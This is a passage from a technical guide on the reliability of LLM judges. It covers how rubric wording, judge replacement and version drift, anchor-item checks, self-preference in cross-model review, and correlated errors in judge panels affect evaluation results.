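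The effect of asking for reasoning depends on the judge. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured how much a judge's precision varied across four nearly identical wordings of a prompt. When they added step-by-step reasoning to a detailed prompt for rating how natural a dialogue sounded, the variation fell from 0.10 to 0.01 for GPT-4o but rose from 0.21 to 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also became less consistent on the other four criteria. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the amount of internal reasoning and found no effect on accuracy or leniency, but their judges were given the correct answers.

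Yorke had no human labels, and most Arena-Hard prompts have no answer that is easy to check. One exception is a prompt for a computer program that includes three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed them. In a trial of the experiment in May, the judge gave the failing program a decisive win under the default set-up but favoured the working one under the accuracy-first criteria. When Yorke repeated the default set-up in August, that verdict also reversed. This is a single case, but it shows that the choice of rubric can determine whether a broken program wins.

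In May, Yorke had also replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges under the default instructions, and both preferred the working program. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the aggregate by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3 percent of outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the aggregate by 3.97 points and changed 35.0 percent of outcomes.

Yorke ran each of these judges only once, so the analysis could subtract only the default set-up's disagreement between May and August. That leaves an excess of 19.0 points for Gemini, compared with 5.7 points for the accuracy-first criteria, calculated the same way. Changing the judge therefore seems to have mattered more than changing the criteria, but the generation settings and the provider's software differed too.

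### Whether judges follow their rubric

A judge can also depart from the rubric it has. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked four judges to compare answers from an earlier version of Arena-Hard on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. The researchers tried to predict the overall verdict $o_i$ from the five criterion scores $f_{ij}$:

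$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judges combined them in a more complicated way. If the verdicts followed from the criteria, little variance should have remained unexplained. The better of the two versions left this much:

| Judge | Unexplained variance in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
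| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4 to 90.5% |

Some of this variance is consistent with the rubric, which told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject at hand. A judge could reasonably give correctness more weight for a program than for a poem, but an equation with the same weights for every question would leave part of that difference unexplained. Even so, sensible changes in the weights can't easily explain 90 percent. The judges are old models by now, though.

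Most pairs of the five criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so an answer that scored well on style usually scored well on correctness too. The five scores are therefore weak evidence that the judge assessed five different qualities.

An evaluator who wants the criteria to determine the result can collect only the criterion scores and have a script combine them with weights chosen in advance, so that the judge no longer weights the criteria implicitly. This doesn't make the scores independent of one another. Scoring each criterion in a separate call can change the scores considerably, although Feuer and colleagues found that the ranking of the models stayed the same.

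### A new wording or a new question

Suppose the original fence rubric measures how well an answer serves the user. Rewording it as "Rate how useful this answer is to the person who asked" should not change what it measures. If the new wording changes many more verdicts than rejudging with the original wording does, the measurement is unstable. A rubric that says "Rate whether the claims about paint are accurate" measures something else, so a friendly answer can correctly score 8 on usefulness and 3 on accuracy.

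Choi and colleagues count only small changes, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and a few synonyms, as preserving the meaning. They regard a reordered rubric or a reframed task as a new measuring instrument whose consistency needs a separate test.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much a judge's results can differ between rubrics that share a definition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 prompts that all defined a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information. The prompts asked the judge either to check each claim separately or to make an overall assessment, with or without an expert persona. Each of these four combinations had three wordings.

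The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. Wording alone accounted for most of that range, since two prompts with the same structure and kind of persona gave 13.3 and 33.3 percent. Across the six models, the largest gap between wordings of the same combination of structure and persona averaged 10.8 points, while changing the structure or the persona changed the share by only 2 to 3 points on average.

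Zhang did not repeat any prompt unchanged, but random variation can't plausibly explain a 20-point gap. Even if 20 percent of verdicts changed on a rerun, the harmful rates from two runs over 400 responses would typically differ by only about 2 points.

The harmful rate varied by 39.6 points on requests for copyrighted text and by less than 6 in every other category. The "actionable information" test doesn't clearly apply to song lyrics, so the judge had to interpret the definition, and the prompt's wording seems to have influenced how it did so. Adding a rule for copied text would probably help more than averaging scores across 12 prompts that all lack one.

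Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, used both kinds of change. Under their standard rubric, the judge picks the better or correct answer. Under the evidence-first rubric, the judge checks facts and compliance with the instructions before choosing. Under the strict rubric, any material error is grounds for an answer to lose. One test item asks for an eight-character password, and one of the two answers has ten characters. A judge might prefer the longer password under the standard rubric because it is more secure and reject it under the strict one, and that reversal would be correct. The evidence-first rubric changes the method more than the goal, so reversals under it are harder to justify.

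Ba and colleagues had five small open models judge 619 pairs under all three rubrics and in both orders. They did not report how often each rubric changed a verdict. They combined sensitivity to rubric and order with two measures of uncertainty to estimate which majority verdicts were likely to be wrong. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the majority was wrong on 37.1 percent of all pairs and on 23.8 percent of the half with the lowest estimated risk. The best simpler method, which used only the judges' votes under the standard rubric, had an error rate of 26.5 percent in its lowest-risk half. Each half has about 40 pairs, so the two methods differ by roughly one wrong verdict.

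The method also assumes that, for each judge, a new rubric shifts every pair by the same amount in log-odds. A strict rubric that affects only pairs with an obvious error doesn't fit that assumption, so comparing the verdicts on each pair directly is more informative.

Evaluators should write and save the alternative rubrics before they see any results. In Zhang's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower harmful rate than Kimi K2.5 under only one of the 12 prompts. (Claude was also judging its own responses, and self-preference can survive a detailed rubric.) An evaluator who tried all 12 and published only that prompt's results could call Claude the safer model, and the prompt itself would not look suspicious.

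The evaluator should also record in advance what a changed verdict would mean under each alternative rubric. Otherwise it's tempting to call a reworded rubric equivalent to the original if the result holds, and to say it measures something else if the result changes. Two people who haven't seen the scores can apply both rubrics to 20 or 30 of the stored outputs. If each person's verdicts often differ between the rubrics, and the two people agree about which verdicts should change, the new rubric probably measures something else.

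## Replacing the judge model

A new judge model can score the same outputs differently even when the rubric, aliases and order stay the same. Whether this matters depends on how the scores change. Suppose the old judge gave two plain answers to household questions an average of 8 out of 10, and two supportive answers an average of 6. The instruction to be supportive then seems to lower the average score by two points.

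A harsher judge might take two points off every answer, which is a severity offset:

| | Plain 1 | Plain 2 | Supportive 1 | Supportive 2 | Plain average minus supportive average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| New judge | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Both averages fall by two points, so the gap between the conditions stays the same. Claims based on absolute scores can change, however. With a pass mark of 7, three answers pass under the old judge and only one passes under the new judge.

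A new judge might instead use less of the scale:

| | Plain 1 | Plain 2 | Supportive 1 | Supportive 2 | Plain average minus supportive average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| New judge, half the range | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| New judge, one score only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If a judge compresses its scores into half the range, the gap between two answers halves but their order stays the same, and the evaluator can rescale the scores to restore the gap. Rescaling can't recover the gap if the judge gives every answer a 7, because the scores no longer distinguish between answers.

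The new judge may also value different things, perhaps warmth over accuracy, and so change which answers rank higher:

| | Plain 1 | Plain 2 | Supportive 1 | Supportive 2 | Plain average minus supportive average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| New judge | 7 | 5 | 9 | 7 | −2 |

Each judge's overall average is 7, so comparing those averages would reveal nothing, yet the conclusion has reversed. No conversion can fix this either, because the new judge gives a 7 both to an answer that used to get 9 and to one that used to get 4. (If the new judge had only swapped the scores of the two plain answers, the gap would have stayed at 2.)

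Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write the score that judge version $v$ gives output $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\right)$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of the judge's assessments on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ is the weight on each, $b_v$ is an offset, and $g_v$ is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. A change in $b_v$ shifts all the totals equally, a flatter $g_v$ reduces resolution, and new weights can change the order of the outputs. In practice, replacing the judge can change all three at once.

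### How large an offset can be

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on the exam's scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. All 12 judges correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because correlation ignores a constant offset. A team that chose a replacement judge by correlation alone could therefore shift its average scores by 219 points without noticing.

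Educational testing often handles severity with a many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to summaries scored from 1 to 5:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} = c+1)}{P(\text{score} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

The quality of summary $i$ is $\theta_i$, the severity of judge $r$ is $\rho_r$, the difficulty of scoring well on criterion $d$ is $\delta_d$, and the difficulty of moving up from score $c$ is $\tau_c$. A judge's severity is constant in log-odds, so it takes fewer points off a summary near the bottom of the scale, where the score can't drop much further.

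A single severity term can't describe a judge that is harsh on good work and lenient on bad. Sunkavalli checked for this with four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained people. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by quality using one person's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other's, so that errors in one person's marks would not create a false pattern. In two sets, all 11 judges were harsher on the better essays. Another set showed no such pattern, and in the last it was mostly reversed. Adding a constant to the scores in the first two sets would leave weak essays scored too high and strong ones too low.

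*WorldCast* had GPT-5.5, GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the same stored outputs, and the order of the 12 competing systems largely held. GLM-5.3-Flash gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was more conservative. The paper shows the comparison only as a chart and reports no rank correlation. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, overall scores ran from 5.6 to 72.8, so most systems were too far apart for a moderate disagreement to reorder them. The prompts also included human-written notes for each case on what the output had to show, which left judges less room to apply their own priorities. Nano Banana Pro and Gemini Omni were only 1.2 points apart, and two systems that close could swap places even if the overall order largely held.

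### Whether a judge from another provider reaches the same conclusion

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether confirmation by a second provider's judge makes a conclusion more trustworthy. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had five judges compare stored answers from nine chat systems. The 4,000 comparisons covered 33 pairs of systems and came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for one of two anonymous answers. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflicted, the comparison counted as a tie.

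A judge's result for two systems counted as a conclusion if the win rate it gave one of them differed from 50 percent by more than 1.96 standard errors. A second judge replicated the conclusion if its result passed the same threshold in the same direction. By this standard, the human votes gave a clear winner for 23 of the 33 pairs.

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones −1. Nine systems form 36 pairs.

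| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs in the opposite order | Clear conclusions that matched the human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

The researchers had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. They tested replication with the three cheap judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, 80 percent of a single judge's conclusions matched the human votes, compared with 90 percent of replicated ones. This supported their hypothesis, but all of the gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna and Haiku agreed on eight conclusions, seven of them right, and left the other 15 pairs undecided. Luna and Flash-Lite had the same totals. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all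 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong, so replication added nothing. Without human votes, an evaluator would not know which of these situations applied.

Luna's low tau came mainly from systematic differences between its preferences and those of the human voters, not from random noise. Three unchanged runs gave the same verdict on 81 percent of the repeated comparisons. When an Anthropic system faced a rival, Luna scored it 0.245 higher than the human voters did, on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1. Human votes put the three Anthropic systems in the last three places, so raising their scores was bound to disturb the ranking. Collecting more verdicts didn't help much, as Luna still failed to match the human winner reliably on 16 of the 23 pairs with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

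Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so the result may reflect that setting rather than the model. The researchers also dropped a planned sixth judge for logistical reasons after they had seen the three Claude judges' results. A vote records which answer one user liked, which may not be the correct one. All three cheap judges disagreed with the voter on 15.8 percent of the comparisons where each picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5 percent. The difference may arise because the judges share a bias, or because the voter sometimes picked an answer that most readers would find worse.

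### Comparing two judges with their own repeats

Two judges with identical preferences can still disagree often, because each judge's verdicts vary between runs. The evaluator should therefore rerun both judges unchanged and calculate the excess disagreement, as with two rubrics. In Yorke's Arena-Hard data, kappa was 0.44 to 0.55 between different judges and 0.76 between unchanged runs of GPT-4.1, so part of the disagreement came from GPT-4.1's own noise.

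A judge can agree with another judge more often than it agrees with itself, though. If one judge picks the treated answer 70 percent of the time and another always picks it, they agree 70 percent of the time. The first judge agrees with itself only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Their excess disagreement, which is the disagreement between them minus the average of their disagreement with themselves, is still 30 − (42 + 0)/2 = 9 points.

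Disagreement between judges can also be more informative when each judge scores the same outputs consistently. For example, Ayyagari's Gemini and Claude judges consistently disagreed about the same two models.

### When a newer version replaces the old one

A newer or larger judge is not necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges on four datasets with human or reference labels. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7. Between successive Qwen3 sizes, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a significant gain after correction for multiple tests, and only on two of the four datasets. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46.3 to 61.7 percent. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before it. The more accurate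 judges changed fewer verdicts when the answers swapped places, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7 percent.

Similar accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable. If a new judge corrects 40 of the old judge's errors on LLMBar's 419 pairs and makes 38 new ones, accuracy rises by half a percentage point while 78 verdicts change. The difference in accuracy would not be statistically significant, but a comparison between conditions could change if the new errors mostly affect one of them.

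Zhang and Yang directly measured changes in scores and order. They froze the weights of three pairs of open models and had each version score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table shows how many standard deviations the average score moved and the tau between the two sets of scores.

| Upgrade | Change in the average | Tau, old version with new | Tau, each version with its own repeat |
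|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 and 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 and 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34 and 0.76 |

Gemma's average change was small and could be zero, but its scores changed more at both ends of the range. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. It also followed the reviewers' soundness scores more closely than any of the other five models, so its new ranking of the proposals may well be an improvement here.

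Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so reading the explanations would not have exposed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. The old version's scores were already noisy, which explains some of the low tau.

Swapping to a different model family was at least as disruptive. Across 12 such swaps among the six models, the median tau was 0.30.

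### Testing a new judge on anchor items

Anchor items are outputs that the evaluator keeps fixed and has both judges score before relying on the new one. Zhang and Yang used 48 proposals, of which 12 were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. Each version scored every proposal three times. The test asks three questions in order:

| Question | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | Over half its scores are identical, or the gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
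| Has the order changed? | Tau between the versions is below both versions' tau with themselves | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has only the level moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10 percent of pass-or-fail decisions | Calibrate the scores on the anchors |

The share of identical scores is a more reliable sign of lost resolution than the gap between sound and flawed anchors. Mistral Small 3.2 had a gap of 0.24, so close to the limit that only about half of random redraws of the anchor set triggered the alarm.

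The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the two disagreed on 12.5 percent of pass-or-fail decisions. DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one, and they disagreed on 16.7 percent. Both pairs kept a clear gap between sound and flawed proposals, so the researchers decided to calibrate in both cases.

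But these trials used only the resolution and pass-or-fail thresholds. The order question would have changed the answer for the GPT pair. Tau between the versions was 0.85, below each version's tau with itself (0.89 or 0.92), so the table, applied literally, calls for rescoring. A shortfall of 0.04 may not matter in practice, and a rule with no margin will reject almost any new judge that isn't a near copy of the old one. It makes more sense to decide beforehand how large a shortfall would matter, and to put a confidence interval around the measured shortfall.

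Anchors can also give a wrong estimate of the size of a change. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter on 220 other proposals, compared with 0.45 on the anchors. Pass-or-fail disagreement on those proposals was 33 percent, and calibrating on the anchors reduced it to 19 percent. The calibration used an isotonic map, a conversion that never reverses the order of two scores, so it couldn't correct changes in ranking. For Gemma, every conversion the researchers tried predicted the new scores less accurately than the unconverted old scores did.

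About 24 anchors were enough for judges without a resolution problem, as long as the set included both good and bad items. In a comparison between plain and supportive answers, the anchors should come from both conditions, because a judge that has started to reward warmth might look unchanged if it is tested only on plain answers.

### If the judge changes partway through a study

Suppose the evaluator judges all the plain answers in the first week and the supportive ones in the second, and the provider updates the judge in between. If the new version is two points harsher, as in the first table of this section, the plain answers average 8 and the supportive ones 4, which doubles the true gap. Judging both conditions in one random sequence would spread the effect of the update over both. Requesting a dated version of the model and finishing the run quickly also reduce the risk.

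Rescoring a few fixed items reveals most updates to a judge model. Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, between days and at the end. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable after scoring the Portuguese essays and returned no scores for the 12 repeated essays. Sunkavalli kept its complete Portuguese scores and did not replace it with another judge for the English essays.

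An update that leaves the service running is harder to notice. Updating from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points, which could be mistaken for a sharp decline in students' writing. In simulations, rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time each. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor that mixes human-labelled anchors into a stream of new outputs. The anchors never change, so only a change in the judge can shift their scores. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash to imitate an unannounced update, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs. An ordinary significance test, repeated at the 5 percent level after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams where nothing had changed. An evaluator without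 a method designed for continuous monitoring should therefore check only a few times, on a schedule set in advance.

If the old version is still available, it is simplest to finish the study with it and run the new version separately on all the outputs. If the old version is gone, the evaluator should rejudge everything with the replacement, including outputs that already have verdicts, which is possible because the outputs are frozen. The outputs that both judges have scored show whether the level, scale or order of the scores changed. The evaluator can't rerun a withdrawn judge, so they will know how noisy it was only if they ran an unchanged repeat early in the study.

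Calibration is the fallback when rejudging everything costs too much. The evaluator should report both the original and the converted scores, but not pool them if the anchors show that the order has changed. Naming a replacement judge before the study starts helps, as does naming alternative rubrics.

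## Reviewing with several models

An evaluator can also have several judges score the same frozen outputs. This is called cross-model review when the judges come from different developers. It is meant to remove self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own model's outputs higher than other judges do, and to let the other judges outvote a mistake that only one of them makes. Blind cross-model review reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. It also corrects fewer mistakes than the number of judges suggests, because the judges tend to make the same ones.

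### Holding the answer fixed

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure self-preference, because a model that writes the best answer ought to pick it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a Stanford study of medical answers, compares how different judges rank the same answer. If $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, with 1 as the best rank, and there are $J$ judges, the study's main measure is

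$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

The study's Answer Rank Bias is the average rank that outside judges give an answer minus the rank that the answer's own model gives it. It is positive when a model ranks its own answer closer to first than the other judges do.

In an invented example, chatbots W, X, Y and Z answer the fence question, and each ranks all four answers:

| | W's answer | X's answer | Y's answer | Z's answer |
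|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge W | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge Z | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Outside judges' average | 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Answer Rank Bias | 0 | 0 | +0.33 | +1 |

W ranks its own answer above all three competitors, but its bias is 0 because the other judges also rank W's answer first. Z has a bias of +1, even though it ranks its own answer above only one competitor. A simple win rate would have wrongly identified W as the more biased judge.

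Y gets +0.33 even though it ranked the answers exactly as W and X did. Z ranked its own answer higher, which pushed Y's answer down and worsened Y's outside average. In a strict ranking, this effect multiplies the average bias by $J/(J-1)$, so it matters most in small panels.

### Eight judges and 620 medical questions

The Stanford researchers used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. All eight answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search platform. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, blind and in a random order. It scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them by overall clinical judgment.

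Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions better than the outside judges ranked them (95 percent interval 1.18 to 1.26). The largest possible shift is seven positions. Removing the spillover lowers the average to about 1.07.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers | Answer Rank Bias | Score bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
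| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The score bias is the same comparison made with rubric scores, and its result can differ sharply from that of the ranks. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did but ranked them above 93.7 percent of their competitors. The likely reason is a severity offset, meaning that Terra scores all answers lower than the outside judges do.

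Hiding the names did not reduce the bias. When the researchers named the author of every answer to 200 of the questions, the average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, a change of −0.094 (interval −0.148 to −0.040). In the KAIST experiment, a self-label raised scores, but that label explicitly identified the judge's own work. A judge may not recognize "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name. Removing the rubric also made little difference; the bias was 1.26 positions on 100 questions.

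The 1.22 figure was calculated with the other model from the same developer counted as an outside judge. In a separate comparison, the two judges in a family ranked their family's answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't isolate how the siblings ranked each other's. But neutral siblings would have roughly halved the effect, so they probably favoured each other's answers almost as much as their own. A second model from the same developer is therefore a poor outside judge.

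The bias was smaller in 200 simulated consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first among the eight models when judges saw two turns and last when they saw all eight turns. Its own-answer win rate fell from 72.6 to 29.9 percent, but its Answer Rank Bias fell only from 0.62 to 0.41.

Each model wrote one answer per question, and the researchers ran each judging condition once. Their blinded physician review is unfinished, so the study shows that the judges disagree about their own answers but doesn't show which of them is right.

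### Why a strong model can look biased

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the wrong comparison can be badly misleading. The study used one judge from each of four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The judges compared every pair of candidates on 194 prompts in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. No judge evaluated its own outputs, so the study measures preference for a model family.

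A judge's support for a candidate is the average share of the win it gives that candidate, with half a win when its verdicts conflict. The researchers split the support of judge $j$ for candidate family $c$ into

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. Both terms average zero across the four candidates, and $\gamma$ also averages zero across the judges.

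One could compare a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three families. The other families' strengths average $-b_f/3$, and the judge's extra support for them averages $-\gamma_{ff}/3$, so the difference is $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$. A judge from a strong family therefore looks biased. Comparing the judge's support for $f$ with the other three judges' support for $f$ removes the strength term and leaves $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$.

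| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Same candidate, different judges | Same judge, different candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | 0 |

(Differences come from unrounded figures.) Qwen and Yi show the same preference of 7.6 points when the candidate is held fixed. The last column is misleading because it makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral. Its measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the candidates' estimated ability.

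Familiar wording may explain much of the preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for same-family preference fell from 0.299 to 0.116. Good writing might also be easier to predict, so they don't claim that predictability causes the preference. Still, the result fits the KAIST experiment, where judges had no prose to read and showed no self-preference on average.

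These models date from 2024. In 55.4 percent of the verdict pairs, the winner changed when the order changed. Each of these pairs counts as half a win for each candidate, which hides any family preference in it.

### Whether the preference is deserved

Holding an answer fixed removes differences in quality between answers, but the model that wrote it may still be right about it when the outside judges are wrong. A medical model may have access to a recent guideline that the other models lack, cite it in its answer, and then score that answer higher for citing it. Awuni and colleagues cite Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025), who used tasks with checkable answers and found that some self-preference reflects better outputs.

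Questions with known answers can settle this, and so can blind human labels. Awuni and colleagues had two people label 400 pairs. On the labelled pairs that could be matched to every judge's verdicts, the coefficient for same-family preference was 0.370 without the human labels in the statistical model and 0.382 with them. So the quality differences these two people saw didn't explain the preference. But the two agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs, so their labels could have missed smaller differences.

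Another objection is that a judge may just be unsure about hard questions. Mahbub and Feng looked at pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. A judge that guesses will pick its own answer in half of these pairs, even if it doesn't favour it. A fairer test is to give the same pairs to another judge that also got the questions wrong. If the first judge picks its own wrong answer 60 times in 100 and the other judge picks that same answer 50 times, only the 10-point difference can be called self-preference.

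Uncertainty can distort Answer Rank Bias too. A judge that ranks eight answers at random gives each an average rank of 4.5. If the outside judges rank its own answer seventh, its bias is +2.5 without any favouritism. Qwen 3.8 27B wrote the weakest answers in the Stanford study, and its bias of +0.32 is about what it would get if one in eight of its rankings were random. Random ranking doesn't explain the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the outside judges ranked near the middle, or for Claude Opus 5, whose bias would have been negative if it had ranked at random.

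| Possible explanation | Design that tests it |
|---|---|
| The model writes better answers | Compare different judges on the same answer |
| Its judge sees merit that others miss | Use checkable questions or blind human labels |
| Its judge is guessing | Compare it with a judge that fails the same questions |
| Its judge pushes all ranks towards the middle | Check how it ranks equally weak answers from unrelated models |

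There is strong evidence of some self-preference in blind judging, but the size of the effect varies too much for a standard correction. In Popov's experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts lower than expected.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Outvoting works best when judges make different mistakes. Let each of $n$ judges have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the panel's average error is

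$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

A panel of $m$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With nine judges and $r$ = 0.44, that is 9/4.52, or about two.

| Judges | Votes if $r$ = 0 | Votes if $r$ = 0.2 | Votes if $r$ = 0.44 |
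|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

As the panel grows, the number approaches $1/r$, so at 0.44 no panel of any size is worth more than about 2.3 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they picked the better of two explanations. Each item in these three tests had labels from 100 people, and a judge counted as wrong if it differed from the most common label. The fourth test used answer pairs from RewardBench.

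| Test (1,000 items each) | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1 percent of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. With independent judges, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent.

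The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because an evaluator without correct labels doesn't know which judge is best. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5 percent of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge chosen at random would be on average.

Some of the correlation comes from the items rather than the judges, because even independent judges tend to make errors together on hard items. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06, which would still leave about six effective votes. Difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, therefore explains only part of the drop from nine votes to two. Mistakes in the reference labels would also raise the correlation, because every good judge would seem wrong on the same mislabeled items.

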